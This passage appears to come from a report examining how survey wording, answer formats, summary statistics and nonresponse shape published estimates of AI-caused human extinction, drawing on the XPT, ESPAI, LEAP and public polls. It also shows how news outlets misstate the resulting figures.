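| | No examples | Ten examples with known odds |
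|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2% | not asked |
| "1 in X" | not asked | 1 in 30 million |

A cleaner experiment would randomly assign people to the four combinations of answer format and examples. If people who filled in "1 in X" without examples still answered in the millions, the format alone could explain the fall. If people who saw the examples and answered in percentages gave something like 0.00001%, the examples alone could explain it. The fall from 2% to 1 in 30 million is 5.8 powers of ten. By comparing logarithms, the experimenters could report how many of those 5.8 each change accounts for, and how many appear only when the two are combined. Two more groups could see examples no rarer than 1 in 100, which would show whether any list of odds lowers the answers or only one that includes very rare events.

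Each person should also answer only once. The graduates had already given a percentage when the institute contacted them again, and some may have taken the new question as a hint that their first answer was too high.

In the institute's one partial follow-up, Karger said, it repeated the survey with a list that left out the rarest events, and several people simply chose the lowest odds still on offer. He thought these people might be very bad at judging small probabilities, or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, an answer of "1 in 30 million" means little more than "less likely than anything you have shown me", and it would change whenever the list did.

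### Are the examples a distortion or a help?

Examples can also improve an estimate, so the second answers are not necessarily a distortion of what people really think. In the same interview, Karger asked his host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. He said the right answer was around 1 in 50,000.

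That is a single anecdote, and Karger cautioned that nobody knew whether examples help on average. Researchers can test this by asking about rare events whose frequency they know, varying the format and the examples, and seeing which version produces the most accurate answers. Karger described one such experiment, led by his colleague Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts than others. It had only a few hundred participants when he spoke in September 2024.

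Even if one way of asking clearly performed best on other questions, that would not show it works best for extinction, which has no past cases to count. Karger suggests working up to such questions in steps, for example by asking how likely lightning is to kill a random person fifty years from now. Past figures still help answer that question, but technology could have changed the odds by then.

Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, writes that people usually treat a very small probability as zero but tend to overestimate it when asked to think about it. Asking can therefore raise the estimate even before the format or any examples affect it. The institute planned to test asking only for comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. It also planned to test having forecasters judge tiny probabilities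 in simulated worlds, where the researchers know the correct answers.

Morris also reports that some defenders of the precautionary principle use the same confusion to argue for caution. They say that if forecasters can't tell a 0.001% risk from a 0.000001% risk, governments should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger. This would be sensible if errors in both directions were equally common. But a reader of Morris's post replied that people are much more likely to write 0.001% when they mean something smaller than to write a smaller figure when they mean 0.001%, because they almost never think about events as rare as one in a hundred million.

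### Would experts move as far?

Policymakers cite experts on extinction risk, and rarely a group like the 912 graduates. As of September 2024, the institute had not asked experts or superforecasters the second question, so the arguments about what would happen if it did are indirect.

An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity in the discussion under its announcement, expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, because most of the experts had thought about the subject before the tournament and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. A critic in the same discussion agreed, but noted that the public's estimates fell by nearly six powers of ten, so even a much smaller effect could be large. If the new question lowered experts' estimates by a factor of only 600, a thousandth of its effect on the public, a 3% estimate would still become 0.005%, or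 1 in 20,000.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) addresses the same worry about the AI researchers who answer its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The median answer to most of the survey's extinction questions is 5%, and some critics suspect that people who write "5%" mean something far smaller. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, offers several replies.

Her first point is that a person whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels bound to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. That seems right, but the graduates could also have entered 0 or 1, and half of them gave 5% or more for extinction from all causes. People may feel that answering 5% commits them to less than answering 0.01% would. titotal describes an imaginary friend who knows nothing about volcanoes and puts the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years at 5%, because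 a lower number would seem arrogant. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower.

Grace's stronger argument is that many researchers entered 10%, 50% or other large numbers, and it is implausible that all of them meant a minuscule chance. If only those who answered 5% meant that, researchers' real estimates would have an odd gap, with many above 10% and hardly any around 5%.

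She also notes that, as far as she knows, the institute's result has not been replicated, and that even if it were, the lower estimates would not necessarily be better. She also argues that if comparing AI risk with a few rare events made people cut their estimates drastically, those who had thought hard about AI should already have cut theirs, since they would have come across such comparisons. But researchers who had given the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because people who are already worried about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it, which could hide any drop in their estimates caused by that thinking.

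A 600,000-fold fall in experts' estimates seems unlikely, mainly because so many experts give answers well above 5%, but a substantial fall seems plausible. Experts can also anchor on each other's estimates. As titotal notes, once a prominent person has published 5%, others who feel less sure will settle near it, until 5% looks like the moderate position. The XPT gave participants background material that included earlier expert estimates where these existed.

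### Payment, repetition and a thousand years

Forecasters who will never learn the answer have little reason to be careful. Karger and his colleagues tested whether incentives help. They asked 1,500 members of the public to forecast events whose outcomes would soon be known. A third simply said what they thought, a third were paid for accuracy, and a third were paid for matching what a group of superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group.

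Forecasters can't be paid in 2100 for being right about extinction, so for its long-range questions the XPT paid participants for predicting other people's answers. It also asked for each participant's own estimate, without payment. The published figures, including the experts' 3% for AI, are mainly these unpaid estimates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. This may be because careful forecasters see less danger, or because people with middling opinions find it easier to guess what others think.

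Estimates also depend on when the organizer records them. Before any discussion, the AI experts in the tournament gave a median of 6% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.5%. Four months later, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Persuasion or news events may have caused the change, and many more experts than superforecasters dropped out during the tournament. A writer could correctly cite either 6% or 3% as the experts' median. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither group materially changed the other's views, and acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in their ability to predict rare or unprecedented events.

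In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed more sharply. Those worried about AI put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. The organizers then asked about the next 1,000 years and added outcomes in which AI causes the population to fall by at least half and well-being to fall a great deal. The worried group gave 40% and the sceptics gave 30%. The second question differed from the first in content, not form. The groups disagreed most about when the danger would come, so someone who saw only the first pair of estimates would take them for opposites, while someone who saw only the second would think they nearly agreed.

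### Four extinction questions for AI researchers

ESPAI is a better test of how wording affects estimates than the tournament, because its organizers randomly assign different versions of a question. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues for AI research. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 15% took part, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers.

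Nearly all of the researchers answered two questions that mention extinction. For the first, they had to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The second was about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each researcher saw only one of its three versions, which differed in the cause or deadline they named.

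| What the question asked about | Deadline | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "extremely bad" long-run outcome of machines that outperform people | none | 5% |
| extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances" | none | 5% |
| extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 10% |
| extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 5% |

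The researchers' answers were much more stable than the graduates'. The organizers changed the cause, the deadline and the type of question, and the median never moved by more than a factor of two. But every version asked for a percentage and none gave examples of rare events, so the survey did not test the two changes made in the institute's follow-up. It shows that researchers' answers change little with small changes of wording within one format.

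The 10% median for extinction through loss of control is also inconsistent with the lower median for extinction by AI advances in general. Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, alongside others such as deliberate misuse, so it can't be more likely than extinction by AI advances in general. Yet the narrower question received the higher median in both 2022 and 2023. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. A likely explanation is that naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. In a 1993 experiment on flight insurance, Eric Johnson and his colleagues found that people would pay more for cover against death by terrorism than for cover against death from any cause. The effect in ESPAI may be smaller than it looks, because people who estimate in round numbers choose 5% or 10% far more often than 7%, so a slight shift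 in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

The deadline had no visible effect on the median, which was the same for researchers who read "within the next 100 years" and those who read no deadline. Perhaps they think AI will either destroy humanity this century or not at all, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline because they saw only one. Deadlines are hard to ignore when people see several together. In the XPT, each expert answered for three dates, and the AI experts' median for extinction by AI rose from 0.02% for 2030 to 1.1% for 2050 and 3% for 2100.

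Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that when people divide 100% among several categories, their estimates lean towards an equal share for each. Five outcomes would pull estimates towards 20% each, while a choice between "extremely bad" and "anything else" would pull them towards 50%. The median for the worst outcome was only 5%, so researchers did not simply split the total evenly. AI Impacts could still test how much the list affects answers by dividing "extremely good" into two categories for half of the sample.

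### The same 5% from people who had hardly thought about it

A common objection to ESPAI is that researchers who are worried about AI are more eager to take part. AI Impacts asked its respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Only about one in ten called the subject a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most, the median estimate for the chance of extinction or disempowerment was again 5%.

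Grace uses this to show that worried specialists don't produce the headline result, and it is good evidence for that. But if researchers who can't remember ever considering the question give the same median as everyone else, this also slightly strengthens the suspicion that the 5% may come partly from the percentage scale and little from knowledge of AI. On that scale, 5% is a natural way to say "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

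ESPAI's questions cover a broader event than the XPT's. The XPT counted humanity as extinct when fewer than 5,000 people were left, while ESPAI also counts permanent disempowerment. Grace says it isn't clear how much of the 5% represents literal extinction, and that some written comments suggest the share is low. The XPT experts' 3% and ESPAI's 5% therefore answer different questions, although news reports often give both as the chance of extinction.

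The medians have barely changed since the first round in 2016, when the median answer to the question about "extremely bad" outcomes was also 5%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that nearly all the questions have stayed the same. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 but had not published the results by March 2026. The 2023 answers predate the rapid advances of 2025 and 2026, so they are a better guide to how wording affects estimates than to what AI researchers believe now.

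### Every task or every job

The largest wording effect in ESPAI was on estimates of timing. Some researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, which the survey defined in almost the same way. In the combined forecasts for 2023, the chance reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks and 69 years later, in 2116, for all occupations.

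An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every job, and the second date shouldn't be later than the first. But the questions led up to full automation differently. Researchers in the occupations group first considered particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may find it harder to believe that machines will soon do every job.

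Estimates also depend on whether the question gives a probability and asks for a date, or gives a date and asks for a probability. In the 2016 survey, researchers asked when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task gave a median of 40 years. Others were asked how likely this was within 40 years, and their median was only 30%. AI Impacts now asks both versions and combines the answers.

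This matters for extinction estimates that depend on when very capable AI arrives. Suppose someone thinks such AI would have a 20% chance of killing everyone once it arrives. The forecast for tasks gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2047, so the risk of extinction by then is 10%. The forecast for occupations gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. A straight line between those points gives about 15% for 2047, which lowers the risk to about 3% even though the person's opinion about the danger of AI is the same.

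Grace and her colleagues report this sensitivity to wording and treat it as a reason to ask in several ways. It is also a reason to distrust any single forecast presented without its question. But wording may affect estimates of extinction less than estimates of timing, and within ESPAI the extinction answers varied much less than the dates.

### Is the public's concern 4% or a majority?

Pollsters usually ask people to name dangers, choose the worst, or say how likely or worrying a danger is, and seldom ask for a probability. The share of people who seem concerned about AI depends heavily on which question they are asked. American polls from 2023 show this well because changes in opinion within a single year can explain little of the variation.

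An open question does the least to prompt people to think of AI. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organization, asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction. Respondents named AI often enough that it was not an entirely niche concern, but far less often than nuclear weapons or climate change. Such a question measures what comes to mind, so a person who gives AI a 10% chance of ending humanity will leave it out if they can think of three likelier causes or if AI doesn't occur to them.

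A forced-choice question gives respondents a list but still lets them pick only one answer. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. We can learn almost nothing from these shares about how high people think the risk from AI is. If every respondent had given nuclear war an 11% chance of causing extinction and AI a 10% chance, nobody would have chosen AI.

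The same American poll also asked people to rate how likely AI was to cause extinction. About 9% rated it at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. In another American poll that year, YouGov set no deadline, and 44% thought it "somewhat" or "very" likely that AI would cause the end of the human race. In October 2025, a Yahoo/YouGov poll found that most Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity "someday". Some of this increase may reflect a real change of opinion, but "someday" covers all of the future, so even a person who expects no danger for two hundred years can say yes.

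Other answers to the 2023 YouGov poll show that "likely" can't have meant "with high probability in the near future". Only 34% thought humanity was likely to go extinct within the next 100 years, yet 70% called nuclear war a likely cause of the end of the human race. Asteroids ranked above AI, although Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid causes human extinction at about one in a million. Many respondents were probably identifying causes of extinction they could imagine.

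People's concern about an outcome depends on both how likely they think it is and how bad it would be. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023) discusses a YouGov poll from that spring in which 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The poll's other possible causes included infertility, an alien invasion and an "act of God". Someone who sees a 1% chance that everyone dies could reasonably be somewhat concerned, so widespread concern is compatible with low probability estimates.

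| Type of question | Poll | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the most likely cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities, US, 2023 | 4% chose AI |
| How likely within ten years? | Rethink Priorities, US, 2023 | 9% "moderately likely" or more |
| How likely within fifty years? | Rethink Priorities, US, 2023 | 22% "moderately likely" or more |
| How likely, with no deadline? | YouGov, US, 2023 | 44% "somewhat" or "very" likely |
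| How concerned? | YouGov, US, 2023 | 46% "somewhat" or "very" concerned |
| How likely "someday"? | Yahoo/YouGov, US, 2025 | a majority |

A single set of beliefs could produce nearly all of these results. A woman might give AI a 1% chance of ending humanity within ten years, 5% within fifty and 30% eventually, and consider nuclear war slightly more likely. She would choose nuclear war from the list and call extinction by AI unlikely within ten years. She might well tell another pollster that she is somewhat concerned and that AI is somewhat likely to destroy humanity someday. She could then be counted both in the worried majority that a campaigner might cite and in the 96% who didn't choose AI, whom an industry lobbyist might cite.

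Asking for a percentage removes some of this ambiguity but creates other problems. Rethink Priorities reports that Americans' most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, while the median was about 15%. A journalist could report either figure as what "the typical American" thinks. The median was more than seven times the 2% that the Forecasting Research Institute's graduates gave for the same deadline. The two samples differed in education and nationality, and answers can also depend on whether people type a number or move a slider.

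Some people don't use the scale as the pollster intends. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in 1999 that people often answer "50%" to mean they have no idea, which would raise the median for any event that most people consider unlikely. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a survey on the chance of human extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years, excluded everyone who entered a percentage greater than 100 and analyzed the remaining 395 people.

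None of these measures is a substitute for measuring policy support. In the 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, but about 70% wanted the government to regulate it similarly to how the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

Polls taken since September 2026 face an additional problem because many respondents will have recently seen AI researchers' estimates, much as the institute's graduates had just read about lightning and future presidents. Axios reported that millions of people had just discovered that AI researchers give odds of 10%, 20% or far higher. The public's own percentages could rise because the warning persuaded people or because 10% was the first figure that came to mind. Pollsters could look for the difference by also asking whether AI is more or less likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. Remembering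 the 10% figure doesn't directly answer that question, so if only the percentages rise, anchoring is the more likely explanation.

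## What changes between an expert survey and a headline?

Estimates can change again after a survey closes. Someone has to reduce hundreds of answers to one number, which speakers and reporters then put into a short sentence. Comparing questionnaires with news reports about AI shows how several claims changed, but not how readers reacted.

### "Half of AI researchers"

The best-known claim of this kind comes from *The AI Dilemma* (2023), a Center for Humane Technology talk by co-founders Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. According to the talk's web page, half of AI researchers see "a 10% or greater chance that humans will go extinct" because of "their inability to control AI". In The Singju Post's transcript, the speaker says the statistic surprised him, repeats it, and compares AI to a plane that half of its engineers think has a 10% chance of crashing.

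The statistic came from the 2022 round of ESPAI. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the organizers contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and that 738 (17%) responded. Some respondents received one of two new questions. One group of 149 estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Another 162 estimated the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would lead to the same outcome, and their median was 10%.

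The talk got the arithmetic right. A median of 10% means at least half of the answers were 10% or higher, and 62 of the 162 people answered 20% or higher. But the speakers left out disempowerment. A researcher who expects AI to take permanent control while most people survive could have answered 30% and still put the chance of extinction at 1%. The speakers also used the higher of the two medians. If they had used the broader question, about AI advances in general, they would have said "half of AI researchers see a 5% or greater chance".

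AI Impacts had already shortened the wording when it announced the results. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) wrote of "human extinction from AI in general" and put the full question in a footnote. She also used "x-risk" for one result and "human extinction" for the other, although both questions described the same outcome. One reader commented that they had at first thought the different terms explained the two medians.

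Harris and Raskin also spoke to the NBC presenter Lester Holt, whose version was closer to the survey. According to the transcript in *Video Link*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Holt said nearly half of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI "could eventually result in an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". He was describing ESPAI's older question about long-run outcomes, in which 48% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

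Holt's version still didn't mention that AI Impacts had told researchers to assume machines would someday be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Holt also left out the quarter of respondents who put the chance at 0%.

### Did most of the researchers skip the question?

The talk's claim is based on the answers of 162 people, 22% of those who responded to the survey. Most respondents never saw the question, but some critics concluded that nearly four-fifths had skipped it, perhaps because they thought it was silly.

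AI Impacts randomly assigns many of its questions so that it can ask more without lengthening each person's survey. In 2023 it showed most questions to between 5% and 50% of respondents. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 90% answered the one skipped most often. Nearly everyone answered some version of a question that mentioned extinction.

A random group of 162 is small but still informative. If half of a group of *n* people give a certain answer, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*), or 8 percentage points for 162 people. So if all 738 respondents had answered the question, the share who gave 10% or more would probably have been between 42% and 58%. This margin covers only chance in the random assignment. It doesn't account for the 83% of contacted researchers who didn't respond to the survey and may hold different views.

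### One number for many opinions

In early 2024, news outlets reported the results of the next round, in which most of the medians for extinction or disempowerment were 5%. Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, presents the median as if the researchers had agreed on it. The article's first sentence gives a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but the question about losing control was the one with a median of 10%, and it also covered disempowerment as well as extinction.

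IFLScience called the 5% the "mean prediction", but it was the median. The two can differ widely. In 2022, the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5%, but the mean was 14% because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers.

The researchers made a smaller error themselves. IFLScience quotes a passage from their study saying that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave a "greater than 10 percent chance" of extinction or disempowerment. If 51.4% had answered above 10%, the median for that question would also have been above 10%, and none of the medians was. The passage must mean "at least 10%", the wording Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues use for their overall range of 38% to 51% in the published version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The distinction matters because so many people answer exactly 10%.

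To see how much the choice of summary matters, suppose five experts put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%.

| Summary | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | the opinion of the middle expert |
| Mean | 23.2% | the risk for someone who thinks one of the five is right and each is equally likely to be |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.1% | a compromise that treats the answers as rough readings of the same evidence |
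| Share who answered 10% or more | 40% | how common high estimates are |

The five answers add up to 116.1%, so their mean is 23.2%. The expert who said 90% accounts for 18 of those 23.2 percentage points. If that expert had said 30%, the mean would have been 11.2% and the median would still have been 5%.

To calculate the geometric mean of odds, an analyst converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The five answers become about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 9. The analyst then multiplies the odds, takes the fifth root (about 0.065), and converts it back to a probability of 0.065/1.065, or 6.1%.

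This method handles new evidence well. If an accident led all five experts to double their odds, the geometric mean of the odds would also double, just as one person's odds would, and the combined probability would rise to 11.6%. The mean probability would rise only from 23.2% to about 28%, a much smaller change in odds.

However, the geometric mean depends heavily on very low answers. If the most optimistic expert said 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the median would stay the same and the mean would barely change, but the geometric mean would fall from 6.1% to 1.6%. A single answer of 0% would make it zero. Since a quarter of the 2022 respondents gave 0% for an "extremely bad" outcome, an analyst using this method would first have to decide what those respondents meant. People are also bad at distinguishing between tiny probabilities, so a summary that depends so much on them is risky.

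A reporter who wants to describe typical opinion should use the median. A minister who can't tell which expert is right has more reason to look at the mean, because a small chance that the pessimists are right could justify precautions. Neither number measures how much the experts disagree. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) mentions Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, who fell into two groups. When opinion splits like that, the average may describe a view that hardly anyone holds.

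A headline about the 2022 ESPAI can change depending on whether the reporter uses medians or means. The medians for the five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", were 10%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. They add up to 60%, so a chart of them would leave 40% of the probability unaccounted for. The means add up to 99% because of rounding. From 2016 to 2022, the median for "extremely bad" stayed at 5%, while the mean rose from 9% to 14%. A reporter could correctly write either that the typical researcher was no more worried than before or that the average estimate had risen by more than half.

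### A share of people is not a probability

AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against reading the 5% median as "about 5% of people expect extremely bad outcomes". This mistake is easy to make because a percentage can describe either how likely an event is or how many people hold an opinion.

In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing whether it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Thirty-six percent agreed fully or weakly. Nobody gave a probability, and someone who thinks the chance is 1% could call it plausible, while someone who thinks it is 5% might not. An all-out nuclear war would also probably leave survivors, so agreeing doesn't imply any particular view about extinction.

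The result became widely known in 2023, after Stanford University's annual AI Index included it. Improve the News' *Survey* ran it under a headline saying that 36% of researchers "fear" a nuclear-level catastrophe. People can consider an event possible without fearing it, and "fear" suggests that they expect it. The outlet's summary of the case for a pause also says that nearly three-quarters of researchers believe AI could "soon" lead to revolutionary change. They had agreed only that such change was plausible this century.

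The 36% in one news story and the 5% in another measure different things. The 36% is the share of language researchers who accepted a statement, and the 5% is the median probability given by the people who answered ESPAI. A reader who compares them could wrongly conclude that the language researchers are seven times as worried. Comparing the two groups would require asking both the same question.

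A similar confusion can lead readers in the opposite direction. A team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers: "What worries you most about AI?" In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". Intelligibberish went further, stating in its headline that only 3% "worry about the apocalypse".

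The UCL survey's open question, like the one in Rethink Priorities' British poll, shows which concerns come to mind first, and the UCL team says the value of the answers isn't in predicting the future. The answers can't show that the other 97% of researchers think the risk of extinction is low, so they don't support Intelligibberish's conclusion that public discussion of the risk is "badly miscalibrated". Calibration is how well probabilities match outcomes, and the survey measured neither.

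### How a forecast of a vote became a 23% chance

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first report from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI experts for forecasts. The institute announced that "the average expert thinks there is a 23% chance" of rapid AI progress by 2030. It described this scenario as a world in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outperforms any human software engineer.

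The experts had answered a different question. As Yarrow Bouchard points out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress, then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each description at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The 23% was the experts' average forecast of one description's share of the votes.

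The two can differ a lot. To predict the vote, panelists have to consider how likely rapid progress is, how many colleagues would recognize it, and how many would choose "rapid" even if it hadn't happened. Three panelists with very different beliefs could all reasonably answer 23%:

| Panelist's own probability of rapid progress | Votes for "rapid" if it happens | Votes for "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share of votes |
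|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 0.23 × 100% = 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 0.40 × 50% + 0.60 × 5% = 23% |

The published sentence fits only the panelist in the middle row, who expects every colleague to vote correctly. Real panelists may not have done this calculation. At least one later said he had misread the question, and others may also have given their own probability of rapid progress.

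One of the report's authors defended the design in a reply to Bouchard. Experts in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count their votes, so the organizers can reward accurate forecasts. The author also argued that the panel's collective judgment can serve as a proxy for the truth, which would make it reasonable to present the answers as probabilities. This argument requires a nearly unanimous panel. If panelists disagree in 2030 about what happened, the share of votes will reflect that disagreement as well as the pace of progress.

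A scenario could also be the "best match" without everything in its description coming true, because panelists had to choose one of the three. Even the slow scenario included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, so if AI had stopped improving altogether, "slow" would still have been the closest match. Similarly, "rapid" could be the closest match even if AI had written no prize-worthy novels. Even a true 23% chance that "rapid" fits best would therefore not be a 23% chance of everything in its description.

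The institute corrected both the report and the announcement within about three weeks. The report now says the average expert expects that "23% of LEAP panelists will say" the world most closely resembles a rapid scenario that matches some of the claims. This wording is accurate but harder to quote, which may be why the shorter version appeared first. LEAP's question was about what AI will be able to do, but the same mistake could happen with extinction estimates. The institute has also paid forecasters to predict other people's answers to questions about extinction, and a writer could easily present those predictions as the forecasters' own beliefs.

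### Who answered, and who didn't?

About 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 ESPAI took part. Suppose exactly half of them put the risk at 5% or more. The share of all invited researchers with that view could then be anywhere from 7.5%, if every nonrespondent would have given a lower answer, to 92.5%, if every nonrespondent would have given 5% or more. The survey result alone therefore can't establish that "half of AI researchers" hold this view, because nonrespondents may differ from respondents.

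A moderate difference in response rates would be enough to skew the results. If researchers who put the risk at 5% or more were twice as likely to respond as the others, they could be half of the respondents but only a third of the field.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading the questions, saying that many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He particularly objected to having to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. That objection is fair for the question about "extremely bad" outcomes, but the direct questions about extinction or disempowerment don't require the assumption, and their median answers were 5% or 10%.

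Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it, partly because the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. But a more specific question might have produced answers at least as alarming, because the version of the question that named a mechanism, loss of control, had the highest median.

Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation to the survey and suspected that other busy senior people had too, leaving a younger group of respondents. She also criticized AI Impacts for leaving out two conferences on AI ethics. Even a 100% response rate would not resolve that problem, because it concerns who counts as an AI researcher. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. AI Impacts replies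 that it can easily find money for such work, and that it would make little sense to spend about $100,000 paying respondents to make the sample more representative while trying to bias it.

AI Impacts has good evidence that dropouts didn't produce the result. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey. AI Impacts also considered the worst case, in which everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question was among the least concerned. The true median would then be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is also 5%.

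The people who never started the survey are harder to assess. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, though extinction first came up only on the third page. Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave a median of 5%, so worried specialists can't explain the result. But people like Dietterich, who stay away because they reject the premise, could still bias it.

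Based on a small informal poll, AI Impacts thought such people could make up 10% of those who didn't respond, though Grace considers this unlikely. That would be 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them put the risk below 5% and the rest of the field resembled the respondents, the true median would again be at about the 45th percentile of the current answers, which is still 5%. A fairly large boycott could therefore leave the headline figure unchanged. The figure would be more likely to be wrong if many mildly skeptical researchers had skipped the survey because it interested them less than it interested worried ones.

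AI Impacts also found that women were about two-thirds as likely as average to take part, and that they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to take part, but they gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so including more of them would probably have raised those estimates.

ESPAI's response rate was not unusual. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The claim that only 3% of AI researchers worry about extinction comes from the UCL survey, which had a response rate of 4%. Anyone who dismisses ESPAI because too few people answered should be even more cautious about that claim.

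*Scientific American* also overstated its case. Its headline states as fact that the survey exaggerated the risk, although none of the critics had data showing that a different sample would have given lower estimates. The line below the headline, which says the survey "may have been biased toward an alarmist perspective", reasonably summarizes the article.

### Two surveys from 2026

Scribner's chart of "catastrophic harm" from AI by 2030, which had a top estimate of 21.5%, drew on a survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. Readers can't tell from the phrase "catastrophic harm" how many deaths or how much damage would count, or whether it includes a disaster that kills a million people but leaves more than 99.9% of humanity alive. The probability depends heavily on that threshold.

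The XPT shows how large the gap between estimates of catastrophe and extinction can be. Its AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.02%, about a thousandth of the 21.5% in the chart. Some of that difference must come from AI's rapid progress since 2022 and from the choice of experts, so a writer can't use the ratio to convert one estimate into the other. A writer also can't add up the chart's categories to get a total risk, because a single disaster might belong to several of them. For example, criminals could misuse an AI system that also has dangerous capabilities.

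*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This result measures support for a policy. Readers can't infer from it how likely those researchers think a catastrophe is, because some of them may mainly fear cyberattacks or unemployment.

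"Slowing or stopping" also combines two positions. A total of 55% could be 50% who want to slow down and 5% who want to stop, or the reverse. A campaigner for a ban could cite the total either way, but most of that majority would agree with the campaigner only in the second case. "Sound alarm" suggests that the researchers volunteered a warning, when they were answering a survey. Neither the headline nor the summary beneath it gives the number of people invited or the share who replied. Those figures matter more than usual because the survey was published two months after Hubinger's post, and researchers with strong views on the public argument, on either side, may have been especially keen to answer.

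## Does hearing about the risk change public beliefs and policy support?

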